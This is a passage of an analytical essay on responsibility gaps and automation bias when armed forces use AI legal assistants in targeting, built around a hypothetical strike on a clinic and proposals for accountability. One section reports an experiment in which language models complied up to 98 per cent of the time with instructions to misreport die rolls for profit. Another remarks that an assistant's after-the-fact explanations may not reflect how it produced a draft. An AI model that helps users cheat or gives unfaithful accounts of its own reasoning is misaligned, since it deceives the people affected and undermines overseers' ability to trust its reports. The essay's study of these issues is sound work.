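*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines, for which the first premise raises no problem. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do and accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a candle's owner is to blame if it burns the house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is to blame if it explodes.

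No manual can reliably describe a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Nobody in the building gave it a wrong command. The error isn't a defect, since the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias doesn't think people will give up such machines, so he concludes that they will have to deal with the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

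Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an AI-flown aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people, and the more independently it chooses, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commander sent it out but didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to answer for what they do.

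He adds the moral premise that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, which he considers the least respect an army owes its enemies. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they couldn't control. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer blamed for the deaths.

### Objections to the premises

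Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reject the first premise. They propose that a person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office. That person would have to explain any deaths and perhaps resign over them, which is a kind of accountability. But the agreement wouldn't make them criminally liable, because agreeing in advance doesn't supply the intent or knowledge that a crime requires. The agreement also isn't very freely given if an officer has to sign it to get promoted.

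Other critics attack the second premise. Himmelreich (2019) disputes that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, describes an argument by Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer that one can always blame the people who took the risk or contributed, however slightly, to the harm. Oimann replies that blaming an engineer for a poor design doesn't show that anybody is responsible for a particular killing by the weapon.

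Her reply is weaker than it seems. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, but he is still responsible if he kills a pedestrian. Likewise, if deploying a machine was reckless, the people who deployed it can be responsible for the harm it causes without having foreseen each victim.

In the remaining cases, deploying the machine was reasonable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Oimann also discusses, compare these cases to the failure of a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a set level of stress, and if it fails below that level, somebody is at fault. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, the deaths may be an accident for which nobody should be blamed. This reasoning works for bridges because someone sets the standard openly and can defend it. Nobody has set an equivalent standard for AI legal advice, so an armed force that called a wrong answer an accident would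 be defining the acceptable error rate after the event.

Another objection is that in most alleged gaps somebody was at fault, but investigators can't prove who. Dan Saxon expects the recordings made by autonomous drones to make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility. Oimann objects that even a perfect record would show only who caused what, not who deserves blame. She is right about Sparrow's aircraft, where blame is still unclear even though he stipulates all the facts. But in real strikes the facts are usually missing. A military that doesn't know whether it used AI in a strike can't tell whether there is a true responsibility gap or only a lack of evidence.

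### Heller and Bo

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics who warn of responsibility gaps hold machines to a standard that human armies don't meet. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that a normally reliable cruise missile will sometimes malfunction and kill civilians, and that a soldier may attack a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank, neither of which is a crime. He concludes that gaps created by autonomous weapons would matter only if they were "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects machines to become better than people at recognising targets, which would mean fewer such mistakes.

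Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that human warfare has an accountability gap but does not accept that the gap is inevitable. (AWS are autonomous weapon systems.) She also doubts that the human gap can be compared with the machine one, because armed forces mostly use AI together with people, and the errors of each feed into the errors of the other. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility is already spread among people without AI. The officer who estimated the casualties feels that the commander forced the number down, the commander thinks the information was good, and both can blame the deaths on flawed intelligence.

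Bo sees two ways this could get worse. Courts could put the blame on the operator, as has happened to pilots after crashes of highly automated aircraft, or responsibility could become "so diffused and obscured that it is effectively erased". When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) agrees that the debate should cover people and machines working together. He calls it an empirical question whether software that proposes targets helps or hinders the people using it. He adds that automation bias does damage only when the machine is wrong, and that when the machine is right, the danger comes from the person who overrules it. He doesn't return to Bo's points about accountability.

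Heller's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to use a weapon, since fewer civilian deaths is a very strong reason to use it, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the civilians who still die. His point about automation bias is also a stronger argument about accuracy than about accountability. Suppose the major in the clinic case signs 40 drafts unread and 37 are correct. Those 37 do no harm, but the major was just as careless in signing them as in signing the other three.

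### The view that people always decide

A simpler reply is that a human always makes the decision, so there is no gap. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles state that human beings will "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of its systems. Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer whom Oimann cites, classes weapons as objects and soldiers as subjects, so that a weapon can't take over anyone's responsibility. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, also insists that commanders, engineers and political leaders stay responsible for the choices machines enable. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among its members.

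In a 2022 piece for the Lieber Institute on the Pentagon's principles, law professor Chris Jenks agrees that machines can't bear responsibility, but he asks whether a human will therefore be responsible for every mishap. In his example, a pilot and an AI drone each hit a school after mistaking it for an enemy command post. If the pilot's mistake was reasonable, nobody is legally to blame. An armed force that promises to find somebody responsible for the drone's mistake is therefore going beyond what the law has ever required for the pilot's.

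So the claim that people always decide is true of most military AI, including the assistant, but it establishes only whose job the decision was, not that anyone did it badly. Jenks mentions one way to find fault at an earlier stage, which the legal scholar Geoff Corn calls "procurement or acquisition accountability". People who tested a weapon would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that it might mistake a school for a command post, and could have limited it but didn't. For the assistant, this would cover anyone who tested it without asking about hospitals, though existing criminal law mostly doesn't extend that far.

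### Why advice is a different case

Matthias considered having a human expert verify every result and take responsibility for it, but dismissed the idea in a footnote. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no senior pathologist. If a pathologist were available, he wrote, nobody would need the program. Military headquarters do have lawyers, and use the assistant so that one lawyer can get through more work, a possibility he didn't consider in the footnote.

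Sparrow also accepted that human approval of each attack would avoid his dilemma for a while. But he noticed that a version of it returns when the human depends on information from an AI system. A fighter pilot may see icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and have only seconds to act and no way to check the icons. If one is wrong, it is hard to blame the pilot for firing.

How closely the major resembles that pilot depends on the kind of error. Matthias thinks a person can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do. This is at least partly true in Variant B, where the assistant relies on an outdated record of the building, because the major can't see inside the clinic. In Variant A, the assistant leaves out the duty to warn, but it has no better information about that duty than the major does. Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, which is short and public,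 states it. The major had the means to check the draft but not the time, and somebody had decided how much time to allow.

The second premise of the gap argument is therefore false for Variant A. Several people could foresee that drafts would sometimes omit a rule, and several could have caught this omission, so the remaining problem is diffusion of responsibility.

### Many hands and crumple zones

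Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* gave the standard account of this difficulty, which he called "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. Instead, he asked whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted willingly, without being forced or excusably ignorant.

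Oimann distinguishes the problem of many hands from the responsibility gap. When many people contribute to an outcome, one can still hold the group responsible, even if it seems unfair to hold any member responsible for the whole. She adds that a person's moral responsibility, like criminal liability, doesn't shrink because others took part, though each additional person gives investigators another set of excuses to test.

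Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The doctors whom Lawton and colleagues call "liability sinks" are in much the same position.

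Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because a worker had left a valve shut after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, and they turned off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It came out later that the managers had known about clogged filters for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

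Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they got too much of the blame. The people who designed the control room and managed the plant had at least as much influence on what happened.

The problem of many hands leaves each individual with too little blame, while a crumple zone puts too much on one person. Criminal courts are more likely to produce the first result because they require proof of an individual's intent or knowledge. An organisation that wants to close a matter quickly is more likely to produce the second because it needs only someone to blame. Both can follow from the same strike, as when nobody stands trial, the major gets a reprimand, and the assistant keeps leaving out warnings.

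The obvious remedies also conflict. To prevent diffusion, an armed force would make one named person responsible for each legal assessment. But if that person is a major with eighteen minutes per target, the major becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Variant A, person by person

Scharf and Bazzy, who proposed treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", begin with a bombed shelter and ask whether the programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are to blame. Thompson's two questions can likewise be asked of everyone behind the clinic strike. The case has so far been about the major and the colonel, so suppose also that the vendor tested the assistant on general questions about the law of war, that an officer at headquarters then configured it to draw on the 2018 American targeting doctrine,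 whose legal appendix is incomplete, and that the analyst accurately reported that fighters were storing rockets in a working clinic.

| Person | What they did | What they knew | What would have prevented the unlawful strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Built the assistant and tested it | It sometimes omits rules, but not which ones | Testing it on attacks against hospitals |
| Configuring officer | Chose its sources | A lawyer would read every draft | Adding Article 13 to the sources |
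| Analyst | Described the clinic and the rockets | Patients were inside and nobody had warned them | Writing "no warning given" in the target folder |
| Major | Signed the draft after eighteen minutes | Clinics have special protection, and drafts can be wrong | Looking up Article 13 |
| Colonel | Approved the strike | The clinic was working, nobody had warned it, and a lawyer had signed | Asking whether anyone had warned the staff |

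Everybody in the table helped to cause the strike, and everybody could have stopped it cheaply. Yet each has a fair defence.

The vendor told its customer that a lawyer must check the drafts, and it couldn't see how the headquarters used them. The configuring officer wasn't a lawyer, chose an official text, and had good reason to expect that a lawyer would supply whatever the text left out. The analyst was responsible for getting the facts right, and did so. The colonel asked for legal advice, got it, and followed it.

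The major has the weakest defence, because knowing about the warning is part of a legal adviser's job. But the mistake partly fits what Jonathan Kwik, whom Bo cites, calls a "forced error", which a person really does make but which earlier decisions in the system had made inevitable. Missing this one warning wasn't inevitable, but missing something in 40 assessments, at eighteen minutes each, very nearly was. A major who had protested and been told to carry on might escape discipline too.

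The outcome is still plainly wrongful. The state attacked a working clinic without giving the warning it had promised by treaty, and killed patients who might have left. The state is responsible for that, as the group usually is when many hands contribute to a harm. But perhaps no individual fell far enough below the standard of their own job for a court to convict them, or even for a superior to discipline them.

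This is possible because each person relied on another's work without knowing how good it was. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error. If the vendor and the configuring officer expect lawyers to catch nine errors in ten, they expect eight to get through, and they may consider that acceptable. If hurried lawyers catch only two in ten, 64 get through. Each person accepted a smaller risk than this because they assumed somebody else was being careful.

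If one officer had done all five jobs, that officer would have picked an incomplete rulebook, never tried the tool on a hospital, known that the clinic was full of patients whom nobody had warned, spent eighteen minutes on the law and approved the strike. Any disciplinary board would call that careless. Dividing the same conduct among five people made the fault disappear. By contrast, if one person had both programmed Sparrow's aircraft and sent it out, with every reasonable precaution, that person still wouldn't have foreseen or controlled the bombing. Asking whether the problem would remain if one person did everything is therefore a fairly good way to tell the two kinds of problem apart. A responsibility gap would remain, while diffusion depends on how an organisation has divided the work.

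The table omits the officer who decided that one lawyer would sign 40 assessments per shift. That officer had more control over the quality of the legal advice than anyone in the table, except perhaps the major. But they never saw the clinic's target folder and had no part in approving the strike, so an investigation that follows the folder from desk to desk may never reach them.

### Whether AI makes it worse

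Human staffs have always divided up decisions, and officers can blame one another, as Hathaway and Khan describe, without any AI. The strikes on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the hospital in Kunduz each involved several people. AI may even reduce the number of people involved, as it did in the Army's exercises with Maven. If diffusion depended only on that number, the reduction should make responsibility much easier to locate.

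But the people who remain each handle far more decisions, so each can more plausibly say they had no time for this one. The new contributors are also harder to hold to account. Schulzke's answer to Sparrow relies on the chain of command, in which everyone has a superior who can question and punish them, but the vendor's engineers are outside it. They did their work months earlier, for every customer at once, and none of them had heard of the clinic.

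A single choice can also affect thousands of assessments. The configuring officer spent perhaps an afternoon selecting sources, and every later draft about a hospital could lack the warning as a result. That choice looks remote and trivial compared with any single strike. An investigator would have to examine all the hospital assessments together to see how serious it was, but investigations normally begin with one strike.

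The largest change is that the assistant, rather than a captain, now drafts the assessment. A captain who left out the warning would have been the first person to answer for the omission. Investigators could have asked what the captain had read and why it seemed sufficient, and the next captain would probably have heard about it. Now nobody is in that position, so the blame has to fall on the major, who didn't write the draft, or on the vendor and the configuring officer, who never saw it. Investigators can still ask the assistant why it left out the warning, but it will generate a plausible new explanation that may have nothing to do with how it produced the draft.

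## Whether human review catches bad advice

In the clinic case, the vendor, the configuring officer and the colonel all counted on a lawyer to catch mistakes in the draft. Courts make the same assumption when they tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully. *From Process to Evidence* objects that this accepts a procedure in place of evidence that it works. Psychologists have collected some of that evidence, though mostly from people who are neither lawyers nor soldiers.

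### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. A person may act on wrong advice, as the major does in Variant B by accepting that the clinic is empty. A person may also fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as in Variant A, where the draft doesn't mention a warning and the major doesn't think of one.

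Undue distrust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the *Vincennes*, whose crew trusted their own mistaken judgment of the Iranian airliner rather than the ship's Aegis system.

Legal professionals sometimes distrust software instead of deferring to it. Many American courts give judges a computed score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on these scores in *Building a Better Lawyer* and found that most had changed decisions little. One study estimated that about half the practitioners who had to use such tools complied only formally. But ignoring a draft takes more work than ignoring a score, because the major has to write another draft,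 while the judge can still decide the case in the usual way.

Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. The more accurate tool is still the better choice if fewer errors get through overall. Suppose a tool makes 80 errors in 1,000 drafts and lawyers catch 70 per cent of them, so that 24 get through. If a better tool makes 20 errors in the same number of drafts and the lawyers, having grown complacent, catch only 10 per cent, 18 get through. The lawyers then contribute very little, catching 2 errors instead of 56.

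### Experiments on military decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which tested 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

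Participants changed their first answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving a suggestion. A random suggestion would agree with the first answer in about half the rounds, so the rate among people whom it contradicted was probably close to twice as high. After advice from AI, people who knew least about the technology switched in 20 per cent of rounds, those with a moderate background in 25 per cent, and those with the most in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, the most knowledgeable group was small, and switching wasn't always a mistake, because the suggestion was sometimes right.

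In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the software was better calibrated, which is encouraging because their course covers AI and military decisions. But fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the researchers can't prove that training made the difference. The cadets were also identifying aircraft, not checking legal advice.

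A second study of American cadets is less reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 cadets worked for three months with an assistant, either a humanoid robot or a person. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The assistant first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. It then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

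The robot was no more persuasive than the human assistant, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their minds after the robot's advice and 10 of 21 after the human's. The cadets seem to have deferred to advice in general, and especially to the latest advice. Some might have changed their minds anyway because they were asked the same question three times. The study can't rule this out, since every cadet received advice.

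In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes. To encourage participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage a strike does. Participants then classified people in images as civilians or enemy fighters, and a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that participants' first judgments were mostly accurate, but that they reversed most of those the robot disputed.

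Professional experience gives only partial protection against bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

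The major is more like these radiologists than the members of the public who were identifying aircraft, because the radiologists were checking a machine's opinion on their own subject. A legal assistant that is right 92 per cent of the time would make far fewer errors than the simulated product, which was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, but it would also give the major much less reason to be suspicious.

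### Lawyers and law students

There seems to be no published experiment on military lawyers checking AI drafts. The closest substitutes are studies of civilian law students.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial with about 100 participants. One group used AI to summarise a rule from five legal sources, and the other worked without it. The AI group's summaries were 50 to 70 per cent better. Everyone then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and the group that had used it earlier still did better, although the researchers had expected it to do worse.

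In the last stage, all the students used AI to revise their own memos. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students had 20 minutes for this, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when mentally tired or under artificially tight deadlines. The major has eighteen minutes per draft and works a twelve-hour shift. Revising one's own memo isn't the same as checking a machine's, but the results suggest that a good lawyer in a hurry can let AI make an answer worse.

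The form of the AI's output matters too. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students assess complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. When AI highlighted passages, the students finished about 30 per cent faster with no measured loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference. By analogy, an assistant that highlighted the relevant passages in the rules of engagement might help the major more than one that summarised them, though it couldn't highlight a warning that nobody had written down.

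Checking a citation properly takes time. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the tool had misstated what the case said, and the only way to find that out was to read the case.

People tend to skip this kind of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, notes that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. The software's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian law and found that Meta AI gave confident wrong answers 31.7 per cent of the time, often by applying outdated rules. Its self-rated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10.

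### Readers who are not lawyers

A colonel may not know that software wrote the assessment a major signed. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how British laypeople respond to legal advice when they don't know who wrote it. Participants read advice on traffic, planning and property law, some from lawyers and some from ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it. When the source was hidden, they rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group rated ChatGPT's advice 7.08 and the lawyers' 6.82.

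The gap is small, and a person's confidence in advice doesn't show whether the advice is right. One question came from someone whose council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT treated the refusal as valid and recommended complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission, whatever its colour. A reader without legal training has little chance of telling which answer is better.

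When Schneiders and colleagues told participants whether the advice came from a chatbot or a lawyer, the difference was no longer significant. Participants were about as willing to act on either, and nobody checked the advice for them. This result is closer to Variant D, where the soldiers know they are asking software.

### When the user wants the wrong answer

Review also assumes that the person doing it wants to find the error. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people with a reason not to. Participants reported ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it:

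| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following the participant's explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on example data the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without telling it to. When they wrote instructions in plain language, as officers do with a chatbot, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But three of the four language models complied 98 per cent of the time when told to cheat fully, and the fourth complied 79 per cent of the time. Human helpers refused much more often, although they were paid to comply. The most effective safeguard was to explicitly forbid false reports in the user's message, but this usually didn't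 stop the cheating completely.

This evidence comes from civilians playing for at most 60 cents, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models have since refused most openly unlawful military requests in tests. But with a setting that favours speed over caution, the colonel could get drafts without warnings and never have to make an unlawful request or ask for a warning to be left out. If the colonel hinted at the same preference to a captain, the captain might ask what it meant.

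### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of hurried review in war comes from Yuval Abraham, who reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name from the AI targeting system Lavender. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, cites his report among others as evidence that such systems have entered the core of targeting. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the Israeli case at length and argue that speed and bias can distort human oversight.

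Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect." In their view, the results reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. They make this point in a footnote that relies on a later *Washington Post* investigation.

Israel says that its forces use AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase, and that other staff and the military's lawyers check the targets at later stages.

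These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The certainty that commanders require affects how many wrong names enter the process, and the length of the review affects how many are removed. An officer could spend 20 seconds on a name and a lawyer could still review the strike later. But the lawyer could catch a wrong name only by rechecking who the person was, not by accepting the identification in the target folder and assessing only the building and the expected civilian deaths. The public accounts don't include how long the lawyers spent or how many targets they rejected, so nobody outside the Israeli forces can tell how much the later review achieved.

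Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a human in such a process may be "ornamental", appearing to have control without affecting the decision. The rate at which reviewers reject targets would be a fairly good test of this. If lawyers reviewed 1,000 targets from a system with a known error rate of ten per cent and rejected only two, their review would be close to ornamental.

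### Two illustrations

If a force strikes 1,000 targets a day and keeps ten lawyers on duty around the clock, they have 14.4 minutes for each strike, assuming no breaks. Keeping ten on duty takes 20 lawyers working twelve-hour shifts. The students in Minnesota had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and summarise one rule. To give each strike an hour, the force would need 42 lawyers on duty at all times. At about 340 strikes a day, the average in the first weeks of the Iran war, ten lawyers would have 42 minutes for each.

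Adding reviewers can let more errors through if each reviewer relies on the others. Suppose three people check each draft independently and each catches 70 per cent of errors. All three would miss an error 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each relaxed because the other two were checking, and caught only 30 per cent, all three would miss an error 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 30 per cent for one careful reviewer working alone. If 80 of 1,000 drafts were faulty, the three careful reviewers would let about two through, the three relaxed reviewers about 27, and the single careful reviewer 24.

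The fall to 30 per cent is an assumption, and real reviewers might relax less. But the first result is also optimistic in treating the reviewers' mistakes as unrelated. If all three check the draft against the same incomplete legal appendix, they will all miss the same warning, however careful they are.

### What improves review

Training probably helps. The West Point results suggest this, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that radiology residents with more training were much less prone to automation bias, though it studied only about 20 residents. General warnings help less. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources badly and struggles with complex mathematics. The students checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics.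 A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would therefore probably help the major less than a list of the rules this assistant tends to leave out.

Some people learn to check AI output by encountering its errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had encountered several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. These ratings are self-reported, and careful students may simply find more invented citations. Stronger evidence comes from a Wharton School experiment, also described by Scientific American, in which participants received feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it. Military lawyers would find such feedback hard to get because they rarely learn whether an assessment was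 wrong.

More time should help, since some of the Boston students said the deadline had made them check less. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that time and other restrictions that force people to engage with the output may reduce the risk but are unlikely to be enough. A lawyer with more time can still accept the draft uncritically. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the software don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

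Another common suggestion is that reviewers should form their own view before they see the machine's. Mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had done so, but that finding is about blame, not accuracy. In both the aircraft and drone strike experiments, participants had to answer first, and many still deferred to the machine. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether answering first helped.

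Writing down the rules before opening the draft could help the major catch some errors but not others. In Variant A, a major who had first written down the rules on attacking a hospital could have compared the draft with them and might have noticed that the warning was missing. This would have made no difference in Variant B, because the major's own view would have come from the same outdated record.

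## Ways to keep responsibility with identifiable people

Better checking would reduce the number of wrong legal assessments, but some would still reach commanders, and somebody has to answer for them. Investigators who start after the strike on the clinic find several people who each relied on the others. Most proposals are therefore meant to settle in advance what each person must do.

### A named officer who gives reasons

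An armed force could require a named officer to sign each legal assessment and explain, in the officer's own words, which rules apply and which facts satisfy them. A signature alone is very little evidence of what the major in the clinic case thought. To explain why the clinic had lost its special protection, the major would have to look up how a clinic loses it. That rule is in Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, and the same paragraph requires a warning before protection ends.

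Senator Schiff's bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements", according to Just Security. Allowing designation by class could make the rule meaningless, because a single general might be the designated commander for thousands of strikes.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Australia's defence policy requires an "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI, and a written record whenever that accountability passes to someone else. The clinic case needs both kinds of officer. Nobody had to sign for the choice of an incomplete rulebook, even though it affected every assessment of a hospital.

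A named officer can easily become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision they had little control over. In a scenario published by The Cove, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. Analysts the officer has never met, from a partner country, have spent sixteen hours building the intelligence. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Typing 20 words of reasons at 40 words a minute would take all of that time, leaving none to check anything.

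The major has only a little more time. Spending five minutes writing reasons for each of 40 assessments would take three hours and twenty minutes of a twelve-hour shift, leaving thirteen minutes per target for everything else. The requirement is fair only if the major can refuse to sign without being punished and the officer who sets the workload must also sign for it. Having to sign for giving one lawyer 40 assessments might lead that officer to assign a second lawyer.

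### Records of prompts, sources and overrides

A log could show how an assessment came about, but it would need to include the question someone typed, the model's version and settings, the documents it retrieved, the draft, the lawyer's changes, and any decision to overrule the software. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. According to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on what to keep, and most concentrate on technical failures and incidents. A log of technical failures would not cover Variant A, in which the assistant produced a draft as intended and the major signed it.

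Records help most when someone was at fault but nobody could otherwise prove it. They could show whether the major ever opened Article 13, or whether a technician had told the assistant to leave out warnings. They would also let an auditor review a year's assessments of medical sites and notice if none mentioned a warning.

The usual objection to traceability is that a log of who did what doesn't hold anyone accountable unless somebody with authority reads it, demands an explanation and imposes a consequence. Warnings that could have saved the Minab school were reportedly on record before the strike, but the Pentagon did not say publicly who had ignored them. At a minimum, someone outside the commander's headquarters should keep the log, so that the people it might embarrass can't edit it.

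### Testing and legal review before use

Nobody in the clinic case tested the assistant on a hospital scenario before using it, although doing so would have taken little effort. If the assistant always omits the warning, one scenario would reveal it. If it omits the warning in 8 per cent of hospital cases, 36 independent scenarios give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. For an error that occurs in 1 per cent of cases, the same chance requires 299 scenarios.

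The scenarios also have to resemble real use. Just Security reports that in early tests the Maven system identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. A legal assistant's accuracy might also fall when coalition members have ratified different treaties, or when a document is missing from its library.

Testing AI legal advice requires a standard for passing. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would let the defense secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if they made no more errors than a trained human operator. Applying that standard to legal advice would require knowing how often military lawyers make errors, and nobody seems to have published that rate.

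Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". It is unclear whether this covers advisory tools. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because legal software injures nobody by itself. A broader reading treats a "method" as a way of conducting attacks, which includes software that helps decide which attacks go ahead. The broader reading is persuasive for an assistant that issues verdicts inside a targeting system, but much less so for a search tool.

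Even if Article 36 applies, a review limited to whether the law prohibits the tool would achieve little, because no rule prohibits legal software and the assistant would pass. Buchan, an international lawyer, argues that reviews should inform commanders, which would make them far more useful here. Reviewers could tell the major and the colonel that the assistant had omitted the warning in, say, five of 36 hospital scenarios. Neither could then reasonably rely on an unchecked draft about a clinic. If the reviewers knew about the omissions and told nobody, they would be at fault.

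Reviews go out of date when a supplier updates the model or an officer changes its sources. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists this among the risks for defence organisations and proposes unauthorised updates as grounds for revoking a system's authority to act. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether reviews happen. Malik and colleagues write that no government has yet published such a review of a cyber tool that uses AI.

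### Limits on the advice software may give

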